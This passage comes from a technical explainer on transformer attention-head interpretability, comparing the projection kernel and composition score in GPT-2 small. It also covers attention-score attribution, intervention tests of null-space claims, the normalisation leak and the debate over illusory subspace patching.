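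That baseline is $r^2/d$, because PK is also the sum of $r^2$ squared dot products between basis vectors, each of which averages $1/d$. For GPT-2 small this gives 5.3 out of 64. Yamagiwa and colleagues also derive the variance for random subspaces, which gives a standard deviation of only 0.11. Trained heads differ so much from random subspaces that almost any pair would pass a significance test. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the average PK between two matrices of the same kind, such as two query matrices, is 7.65, more than twenty standard deviations above chance. Passing the test shows that the weights aren't random, but it doesn't identify which pairs communicate.

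Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest a baseline based on the trained weights. One candidate compares what an earlier head reads as a value with what a later head writes, since the later head's output can't reach the earlier head. Of the sixteen pairings, this one came closest to the random distribution in GPT-2 small, although its spread was still noticeably different.

PK also shows why comparing null spaces directly is uninformative. Applied to the null spaces of two heads, it gives

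$$d - 2r + \mathrm{PK}$$

In GPT-2 small, the null spaces of any two heads share at least 640 of their 704 dimensions, so they overlap by more than 90% even if the heads read completely different directions. It is therefore better to measure overlap between the heads' read subspaces, or between an earlier head's write subspace and a later head's read subspace.

Neither measure depends on the basis inside a head. Yamagiwa and colleagues also criticise the composition score because it changes when one inserts an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two heads. But PK also changes unless the inserted matrix preserves angles, so this criticism doesn't favour either measure. Both measures weight all input directions equally. A squared Frobenius norm is the average squared length of a matrix's output when the inputs have the same variance in every direction, but real residual vectors vary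 more in some directions than in others.

### What the two measures recover

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the measures on the circuit in GPT-2 small that contains the name mover heads and identifies which of two named people receives something. They labelled 36 of the model's 144 heads with a role, mostly following earlier work by Wang and colleagues. They then ranked all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head by each measure and tested whether labelled heads appeared at the top. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and should be around 0.25 for a random one.

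| Measure | Output to query | Output to key | Output to value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

PK beats the composition score in every column, and the composition score is hardly better than chance on average. The two measures agree well over all pairs, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among the pairs that either measure places in its top 3%, the correlations are only −0.25 to 0.19. An analyst who looks only at the strongest connections will therefore get different circuits from the two measures.

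Uneven singular values probably explain part of the difference. The composition score's top connections involve many unlabelled heads in early layers, where GPT-2's QK matrices have their most uneven singular values. The score is also high for V-composition between layers 1 and 11, perhaps because the OV matrices of late layers have uneven singular values too.

The last two rows give reason to doubt the test. Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity, two general measures for comparing matrices, score highest on output-to-value pairs, but as applied here, neither can detect whether one head reads what another writes. Both would stay the same if we rotated one head's subspace into a completely different part of the residual stream. Their top connections are concentrated in late layers, where a larger share of heads have labels (13 of 36 in the last three layers of GPT-2 small, compared with 23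 of 108 in the rest). The benchmark therefore partly rewards picking late layers.

The individual connections are better evidence for PK. It shows strong overlap between the output of head 10 in layer 8 and the queries of several name mover heads. Wang and colleagues had already shown that this head influences the name movers through their queries. These connections are not among the top 30 by composition score. Both measures find connections from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads, but PK finds more.

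The read subspaces of similar heads also overlap. Six heads in GPT-2 small are labeled as induction heads, so 15 of the 10,296 head pairs consist of two induction heads. Ranking all pairs by the overlap of their key subspaces gives these 15 an area of 0.685 with PK and 0.066 with the composition score, compared with about 0.0015 by chance. Induction heads therefore read many of the same directions in their keys, as expected if they depend on the same previous-token heads.

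The advantage is smaller in other models. In BLOOM-560M, PK averaged 0.268 on the first test against 0.141 for the composition score, and in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct the averages were 0.251 and 0.190. For output-to-value pairs in the Qwen model, the composition score did slightly better. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested no model with more than a billion parameters.

Folding in the normalisation also affects these results. Before folding, only 3 of the composition score's 60 strongest connections in GPT-2 small (20 for each type of composition) linked two labelled heads, and after folding none did. For PK, the number fell from 18 to 17. TransformerLens, a library for analysing models, used to fold the weights by default when loading a model, but current versions do not. Analysts using different versions can therefore get different composition scores for the same model.

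A high overlap also isn't enough to tell what the later head does with the information. Using PK, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the value subspace of head 7 in layer 4 overlaps strongly with the write subspaces of many earlier heads. The head attends mostly to its own position, and they suggest that it passes information on to later layers, though they note that the residual stream already does this. Elhage and colleagues describe heads that attend to their own position and have OV matrices with many large negative eigenvalues, so these heads may instead erase information by adding its negative. Both measures ignore signs, so they can't distinguish passing information on from erasing it, but the eigenvalues of the head's OV matrix would help.

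Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues in a similar way to check their account of induction heads. A large composition score shows only that the induction head's attention scores depend strongly on what the previous-token head wrote. Positive eigenvalues of the full path from tokens to attention scores indicate that matching tokens raise the attention score. They found this path extremely biased towards positive eigenvalues.

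### Communication through a few directions

PK misses some known connections. Wang and colleagues found that induction heads and heads that detect repeated tokens influence the keys of head 10 in layer 8 and similar heads, but the corresponding subspaces overlap only slightly.

Two heads might share only one direction but use it heavily. If one of 64 directions matches exactly and the rest are random, PK rises from 5.3 to about 6.2, which would be hard to notice among trained heads. According to Yamagiwa and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues (2024) used the SVD of QK and OV matrices to find that heads exchange information through a few singular directions. In the same circuit, the composition score between heads such as head 10 in layer 8 and the name movers can be high even with only a few singular vectors kept.

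Comparing individual singular vectors makes a single shared direction visible, because its dot product is 1, compared with about 0.036 by chance. But comparing many pairs also makes a large dot product more likely by chance. Two heads with $r = 64$ have 4,096 pairs of singular vectors. Among that many random pairs in GPT-2 small, the largest dot product would be about 0.13, and over all 9,504 pairs of heads it would be about 0.2. Anyone searching for the best match should compare it with these maxima instead of the average.

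Heads with the same attention pattern may also learn to use separate directions. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied previous-token behaviour in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They conclude that this behaviour uses non-overlapping subspaces in the OV circuit. Several heads that attend to the previous token can therefore carry different information, even though their attention maps look alike.

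Their measure is a cosine similarity between matrices, weighted by the data, and they work out its value for random low-rank matrices. In the simplest case, with equal singular values and no weighting, the similarity equals $\mathrm{PK}/r$, so its random baseline is $r/d$. Even in this case, "non-overlapping" has to mean a similarity close to or below that baseline.

The result for GPT-2 small seems to show the opposite, but it uses only the weights and compares pairs of heads only with other pairs in the model. When pairs are ranked by the overlap of their value subspaces, a pair of previous-token heads has an 87% chance of ranking above a pair that doesn't share a role. Two value subspaces could overlap more than most and still share few of the directions along which activations vary on real text.

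### Attributing a single score

Weights give the average connection between two heads, but not the reason a head attended to one particular token. For that, one can split the two residual vectors into parts and multiply out the score. If $x_i = \sum_a p_a$ and $x_j = \sum_b t_b$ after normalisation, then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}} \sum_a \sum_b p_a^T\, W_{QK}\, t_b$$

The parts can be the outputs of earlier layers, or they can be features, which are directions that stand for something a person can recognise. Before computing any terms, one can drop querying parts that lie in the query-side null space and attended parts that lie in the key-side null space. In a model with RoPE, the rotation for the distance between the tokens goes between $W_Q^T$ and $W_K$.

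In the toy head, let the querying vector be $2e_1 + e_2 + 5e_4$ and the attended vector $3e_1 + 2(e_3 - e_1)$. Before division by $\sqrt{2}$, the terms are:

| Querying part | With $3e_1$ | With $2(e_3 - e_1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $2e_1$ | 6 | −4 |
| $e_2$ | 0 | 2 |
| $5e_4$ | 0 | 0 |

The terms sum to a score of 4. The largest term, 6, exceeds the score because another term partly cancels it, so reporting only the largest term would be misleading. The largest part of the querying vector lies in the null space and has no effect on the score.

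The softmax adds a further complication, since only differences between scores matter. Suppose a second token's vector is just $3e_1$. Its score is 6, so the head prefers it, and the −4 in the table is a large part of the reason. To explain why the head attended to $j$ and not to $m$, one can expand the difference,

$$s_{ij} - s_{im} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}\; x_i^T\, W_{QK}\, (x_j - x_m)$$

Any part that the two attended vectors have in common drops out.

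In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied the expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model. They obtained features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to approximate a residual vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Because the sum is approximate, each side of the score has an error term, as well as a constant bias. With 50 active features on each side, the score expands into $52^2 = 2{,}704$ terms, which Kamath and colleagues sort by size.

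They also measured which heads carried a feature from one token to another. For a source feature with direction $v_s$ and activation $a_s$, and a target feature with direction $v_t$ and activation $a_t$, a head's contribution is

$$a_s\, a_t\, (v_t^T\, W_{OV}\, v_s)\, A_{ts}$$

where $A_{ts}$ is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's. This is zero if the source feature lies in the value-side null space.

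In one example, the text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with another "Aunt", after which the model predicts "Sally". The attention scores of the heads that retrieve the name came from two kinds of interaction, one favouring any name and the other favouring names of aunts and uncles. The "Sally" token carries an aunt-or-uncle feature because other heads had earlier attended from it back to "Aunt". In those heads, features for first names on the query side interacted with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of the relevant retrieval heads, the model guessed common names for aunts instead.

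In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", a head matched two things at once. A "Mary" feature in the query interacted with a feature for the token after "Mary" in the key, and aunt-or-uncle features in the query and key interacted with each other. The cross terms were weak, so the table of terms has rank at least 2. The toy head has the same structure, since its score pairs $e_1$ with $e_1$ and $e_2$ with $e_3$. The rank of a table of terms cannot exceed the rank of the head's QK matrix, which limits how many independent matches one head can make.

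In a multiple-choice question, a key-side feature for correct answers also interacted with the query-side bias, so the relevant heads tend to attend to correct answers whatever the query. Features that signal a multiple-choice question strengthened this tendency. A constant on the key side acts like a key bias, which cancels in the softmax unless the model uses RoPE.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains attention scores but not the attention pattern that results from competition between them. They have the terms for every position, including negative terms, but have to look for the important negative terms by hand. They also left the effect of position on attention for future work, so their account of the Aunt Sally example wouldn't explain how a name token attends to the most recent of several titles.

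### Splitting a score without a dictionary of features

The SVD of $W_{QK}$ gives a much shorter expansion, with at most $r$ terms, and requires no trained dictionary. In the toy example, the two terms are $2 \cdot 1$ and $1 \cdot 2$, so each contributes half the score. If a few terms dominate, one can compute the dot product of each term's key-side singular vector with the output of every earlier component. This shows which component wrote the relevant information. The dot product is exactly zero for a component that wrote only to the null space.

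Franco and Crovella (2024) developed an SVD-based tracing method that, as Yamagiwa and colleagues note, identifies circuits between heads from a single run of the model. This has an advantage over comparing weights, because two heads whose weights overlap strongly on average may not interact on a given text, and a weak overlap may still determine where the later head attends.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues' contrastive covariances start from a feature that the researcher chooses. The idea is to compare queries and keys that agree on the feature with queries and keys that don't:

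$$\Delta C = \text{average of } q k^T \text{ over matching pairs} - \text{average of } q k^T \text{ over mismatched pairs}$$

Terms that don't depend on whether the query and key match cancel in $\Delta C$, and the SVD of this $r$ by $r$ matrix gives the directions in which the head compares the feature. Suppose a feature has two equally common values, and the first coordinate of both query and key is 1 for one value and −1 for the other. The product of these coordinates is 1 for matching pairs and −1 for mismatched ones. If the other coordinates vary independently around zero, $\Delta C$ has a 2 in its top-left entry and zeros elsewhere, so it has rank one. A feature with $c$ equally common categories, each with its own perpendicular direction, gives rank $c - 1$.

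This approach can find a comparison that the SVD of the weights would split among several singular vectors, but only for features that someone thought to test. The texts must also be balanced, because if matching pairs tend to be closer together or share a topic, $\Delta C$ will include those differences too. Without RoPE, the rank of $\Delta C$ doesn't depend on the basis inside the head, but its singular vectors do.

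### When singular vectors match features

Just as singular vectors need not match a head's functions, they need not match the features it compares, which can make tracing with them hard to interpret. Suppose a head compares two pairs of features with strengths $c_1$ and $c_2$:

$$W_{QK} = c_1\, a_1 b_1^T + c_2\, a_2 b_2^T$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are query-side directions of length one, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are key-side ones. If $a_1$ is perpendicular to $a_2$, $b_1$ is perpendicular to $b_2$, and the strengths differ, this is already the SVD and the singular vectors are the features.

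If the two features on each side overlap slightly, with a dot product of 0.1, and both strengths are 1, the singular vectors point along $a_1 + a_2$ and $a_1 - a_2$, with singular values 1.1 and 0.9. Each mixes the two features equally, although the features are 84 degrees apart. With strengths of 3 and 1 and the same overlap, the first singular vector is within 3 degrees of $a_1$ and the second within 9 degrees of $a_2$. Singular vectors therefore match features well when the overlap between features is small compared with the differences between their strengths.

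Most GPT-2 heads are therefore unfavourable cases because their singular values are fairly even. The early heads with one or two dominant values are more promising.

Yamagiwa and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who studied in theory and in experiments how the singular vectors of QK matrices correspond to feature directions. If each of a head's features has its own singular vector, and only a few features are active in a pair of tokens, a few of the $r$ terms should account for most of the score. If the singular vectors are arbitrary mixtures of features, the same few features will spread over many terms. This is easy to check in any model. One strong singular value can also concentrate a score, so the check is more convincing if different pairs of tokens have different dominant terms.

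Bushnaq and colleagues do not require the directions to be perpendicular. Like the SVD, their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, but the pieces can overlap and can outnumber the matrix's rows or columns. Training selects pieces so that the model needs only a few of them on any input, and removing any combination of the others leaves its output unchanged, even a combination chosen to do the most damage.

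In the model's attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads. One query piece, active on some forms of verbs like "to be", interacted with two particular key pieces. One of these query-key pairs detects "it" followed by such a verb. If a computation is spread over several heads like this, no single head's null space determines whether the layer uses a feature.

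## Testing by intervention whether a head ignores a direction

If a head ignores a direction, changing a token's residual vector along that direction should not change the head's attention scores or values. Running the model with such a change tests this and also catches mistakes in the null-space calculation, such as a forgotten normalization gain or a transposed matrix.

### The procedure

The test needs a token at some position $j$ and a vector $n$ from the null space in question.

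1. Run the model on a text and record the head's scores and values, along with each token's denominator in the normalisation before the head's layer.
2. Run it again with $n$ added to the residual stream at position $j$, directly before that layer, and hold the denominators at their recorded values. The scores or values that the claim covers should not change beyond rounding error.
3. Repeat the second run with the denominators free to change.
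4. Repeat both runs with a random vector and with a vector from the read subspace, each as long as $n$.

Adding a single vector to the input at token $j$ can test whether the head ignores that direction in the token's query, key and value. The query affects only row $j$ of the score table, the key affects only column $j$, and the value affects the head's output but not the scores. It is better to compare scores than attention weights, because changing one score alters every weight in its row.

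The result of step 2 follows from algebra, so if it fails, the code is wrong or the null space is only approximate. Step 4 shows whether the test could have detected an effect. In GPT-2 small, a random vector has about 0.29 of its length in a head's read subspace, so it should visibly change the key or query. If even the read-subspace vector changes nothing, the vectors were too short. All three vectors should be perpendicular to the token's own vector (after mean subtraction, in a model with LayerNorm) so that they change the denominator equally.

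Residual vectors differ in length between tokens and layers, so it helps to set the length of $n$ as a fraction of the length of the token's residual vector. One can also replace a token's null-space part with another token's, which keeps the change to a realistic size, but the model may never produce the resulting combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both lie in a disc of radius 1, but combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside it. An unnatural vector doesn't affect step 2, since $W_K(x + n) = W_K x$ for every $x$, but it can affect what other components do with the vector.

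### The normalisation leak

Step 3 usually does show a change. RMSNorm divides by the length of the whole vector, including the part the head can't read. If $n$ is perpendicular to $x$ and $t$ times as long, the new length is $\sqrt{1 + t^2}$ times the old one, so

$$W_Q\,\mathrm{Norm}(x + n) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}\; W_Q\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)$$

With $t = \sqrt{3}$, the query halves. If one of two tokens scored 4 higher than the other, the difference falls to 2, and the higher-scoring token's attention weight drops from 98% to 88%.

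| Length of $n$ relative to $x$ | Query multiplied by | Score gap | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 3.98 | 98.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 3.58 | 97.3% |
| 1 | 0.707 | 2.83 | 94.4% |
| 1.73 | 0.5 | 2 | 88.1% |

On the query side, the leak multiplies the whole row of scores by one factor. This flattens attention but can't change which token scores highest, unless the model has a query bias, which doesn't shrink with the rest of the query. On the key side, the leak moves only one token's score towards zero, so the order can change. For example, halving a token's key lowers its score from 4 to 2, below another token's score of 3. A token with a negative score gains attention instead. The token's value halves as well, because keys and values share a denominator. QK-norm removes the leak from the scores but not from the values.

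Deleting the null-space part of a vector is more drastic than adding to it. If the length of a vector in GPT-2 small is spread evenly over all directions, deleting everything a head's queries can't read makes LayerNorm scale up the query by a factor of about 3.5. A score gap of 1 between two tokens then becomes 3.5, and the larger attention weight rises from 73% to 97%. Someone who runs this ablation without freezing LayerNorm's denominator might wrongly conclude that the head depends heavily on its null space.

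The leak can also occur without any intervention. Suppose $x$ is a sum of parts that encode different things, such as position and word type. A head can read one part without interference from the others only if the denominator stays the same whatever values the parts take. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves that this requires the parts to lie in perpendicular subspaces and each part to have a fixed length. Without normalisation, linearly independent subspaces would be enough.

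The fixed length removes one degree of freedom from each part, so a part with only one dimension can take two values, plus or minus a constant. A model could avoid this restriction by normalising queries, keys and values instead of the head's input. In the paper's experiments on adding numbers, this variant was about as accurate on familiar problems (91.0% against 91.4% of tokens) but worse on more complex ones (46.8% against 66.7%).

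The paper also measured how close a small trained model comes to having fixed vector lengths. Vectors within 20% of the median length received 90% of the attention. A 20% difference in length can change a score of 4 to about 3.3 or 5. To simulate interference, the researchers added random noise to the lengths of queries, keys and values. Adding 1% noise in every layer at once lowered accuracy by about 10%, mostly by affecting heads that spread their attention. Heads that concentrated on one token were more stable, and 1% of their attention patterns switched to a different token when the noise reached 11%. In two variants of the model, the same change occurred at noise levels of 7.5% and 5.5%.

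Rescaling the query doesn't change how the keys rank, so the top-scoring key can change only if there is noise in the keys. Suppose two keys have equal length, one pointing along the query and the other at 30 degrees to it. The second key scores higher once it grows about 15% longer relative to the first. At 10 degrees, about 1.5% is enough.

These experiments show how sensitive the model would be to interference, but they don't show that interference occurs. They also treat the noise as independent across heads, although the heads of a layer share each token's denominator. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports that the denominators of a trained model vary little between examples. The leak may therefore be modest on ordinary text and large mainly when an experimenter adds a long vector.

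### Other ways a null-space claim fails

A head can respond to a direction $n$ in its null space if an earlier component reads $n$ and writes the same information along a direction the head does read. For example, if $n$ enters the residual stream two layers before the head, another head or an MLP (the layer of neurons that follows each attention layer) can do this. Holding the outputs of the components in between at their recorded values blocks this route. If the change in the head then disappears, the change came through those components.

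A change in the model's final prediction is even weaker evidence about one head. Makelov, Lange and Nanda found no directions in GPT-2 small that every component after layer 8 ignores, even when they considered only the queries of later heads. They therefore used the shared query-side null space of three name mover heads, which has $768 - 3 \cdot 64 = 576$ dimensions. When the model had to identify which of two people receives something, changing the residual stream along one direction in this space still removed 13.9% of its preference for the right name. Other heads probably read that direction, though the normalisation leak may have contributed.

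A head may also ignore a direction in one role but not in another. In the toy head with $d = 4$ and $r = 2$, adding $e_4$ to a token with the denominator frozen changes the token's value but leaves every score the same, so comparing attention maps would not reveal the effect.

Finally, a numerical null space may contain directions that the head reads weakly. After normalisation, with the gains folded into the weights, a vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical component has size 1 and the largest possible one in GPT-2 small has size $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$. If the cutoff for zero is 1% of the largest singular value, a token whose vector points almost entirely along a direction just below the cutoff can produce up to 28% of the effect that a typical component has along the strongest direction. NumPy's default tolerance in 32-bit arithmetic lowers this limit to 0.25%.

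Varying the length of $n$ helps separate these causes. When the denominator is frozen, a weakly read direction changes the key in proportion to the length of $n$, while an exact null direction doesn't change it at any length. The normalisation leak appears only when the denominator is free to change, and for short perpendicular vectors it grows with the square of the length.

### Why a probe can decode what a head can't read

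A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a model's internal vectors. A linear probe computes $w \cdot x$, and training can place $w$ anywhere in the $d$-dimensional space, including a head's null space, while the head can use only directions that its own weights do not map to zero.

Suppose the fourth slot is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, and two noun tokens have the vectors $(1, 0, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 0, 1, -1)$. A probe with $w = e_4$ classifies them perfectly. The toy head gives them identical keys, because its keys don't depend on the fourth slot and the two vectors have the same length.

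Training the probe on the keys instead shows what information reaches them. A successful probe still wouldn't show that the head uses the property, since the probe might rely on something correlated with it, even the normalisation leak. If plural nouns had longer residual vectors, their keys would be shorter, and the probe could distinguish them from other nouns by length alone.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence from GPT-2 XL that activations strongly correlated with a concept can have little or no effect on predictions involving it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a more geometric example by Konrad and colleagues. A linear probe could decode how a text framed a moral question, but the framing direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction that determined the model's judgments,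 and it had no measurable effect on them.

### The illusion in subspace patching

Activation patching replaces part of a model's state on one text with its value from another text. If the output changes accordingly, the part seems to carry the relevant information. Subspace patching replaces only the component along a chosen direction $v$ of length one:

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x + (v \cdot x' - v \cdot x)\, v$$

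where $x'$ comes from the other text. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can succeed because of variation along a direction that has no effect on the output.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through the hidden vector $h = (x, 0, x)$ and the formula $2h_2 + h_3$. The first slot varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second affects the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. Patching either slot alone doesn't change the output. But patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, because the patch adds half of the difference in the first slot to the second.

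The same can happen in a head. In the toy head, attended tokens that differ only in the fourth slot have the same keys. Patching along $(e_3 + e_4)/\sqrt{2}$ adds half of that difference to the third slot, which the keys do depend on, so the head's attention appears to depend on the fourth. A test of a null-space claim should therefore use vectors that lie entirely in the null space.

Makelov and colleagues found the effect in GPT-2 small on the task with two named people, where the model needs to know which name came first. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains $v$ so that the patched model gives the answer the other text calls for. They found one direction in the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They then split each direction into a null part and a read part,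 using the null space of the MLP's output matrix for the first direction and the shared query-side null space of the three name mover heads for the second. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| Patch | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |
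| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Read part of the direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Null part of the direction | 0% | 13.9% |

Removing the null part of the MLP direction eliminates most of its effect, even though that part has no effect by itself. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect without its null part, so Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful to the model's computation. They also found an effective direction in an MLP whose weights they had replaced with random matrices, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned.

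Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in null directions, so a useful direction can have a large null part. In the copying network, even the third slot, the obvious carrier of the signal, has a null part of $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$ and a read part of $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When they patch with the read part alone, only 20% of the effect remains.

That figure depends on leaving the read part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the subspace the read part spans, which amounts to rescaling that part to length one, so the third slot keeps its full effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic shows that it removes the loss. The test still fails in this network, because the supposedly illusory direction keeps its full effect too. The output reads only one direction, $(0, 2, 1)$,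 so the read part of every candidate points along it. A real MLP writes to hundreds of dimensions, so the test can be more informative there.

Wu and colleagues also question the size of the MLP effect. The patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and a model that barely prefers one name can lose half that preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about what a successful patch means, and less about what this MLP does.

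Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole vector. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two texts' vectors and $g$ the gradient of the output, which gives its sensitivity to each direction. For small changes, patching along $d$ has the effect $(d \cdot g)(d \cdot \Delta)$. Over any set of perpendicular directions that spans the space, these effects sum to $g \cdot \Delta$, the effect of patching everything. One direction can exceed the whole only if the others push the output back. If $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and $\Delta$ and is below 90 degrees, the largest possible ratio is

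$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

In the copying network, $\theta$ is about 72 degrees and the ratio is 2.08, so patching along the best direction from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 would give an output of 9.3. When $\theta$ is 90 degrees, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the direction midway between $g$ and $\Delta$ still does.

A training objective that rewards larger effects favours such directions. Across six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,630 places where patching the whole vector had no clear effect, but patching only the direction trained by DAS had a clear effect in 4,300 of them. Holding later attention patterns fixed removed about three quarters of the combined effect in those places, which shows that much of the effect came from the patch changing those patterns. When they trained the direction to match the effect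 of patching the whole vector, most of the excess effect disappeared.

They recommend reporting the effect of the whole vector next to that of any learned direction. A learned direction with a larger effect than the whole vector isn't necessarily wrong, since the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues trust also has a larger effect (140.7% against 123.6%). But the excess is not extra evidence for the direction.

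Grant and colleagues add that a patch along a dormant direction takes the model outside its natural states by definition, because the direction doesn't vary on real inputs. Some of the resulting behaviour changes appear only in certain contexts, so a patch that looks harmless on one set of texts may not be on another.

### What each result supports

| Result | What one can claim |
|---|---|
| No change with the denominator frozen | The head's weights ignore this vector in the roles measured |
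| A change only with the denominator free | The vector affects the head through its length |
| No noticeable change at natural lengths with the denominator free | The head is insensitive to the vector on the texts tested |
| A change only when the vector enters at an earlier layer | Another component reads it and passes information on |
| A change in the prediction but not in the head | Something else in the model responds to the vector |
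| A probe decodes a property from the residual stream | The information is present, but this head may be unable to read it |
| A patch along a learned direction changes the output | The direction can steer the model, which may not normally use it |
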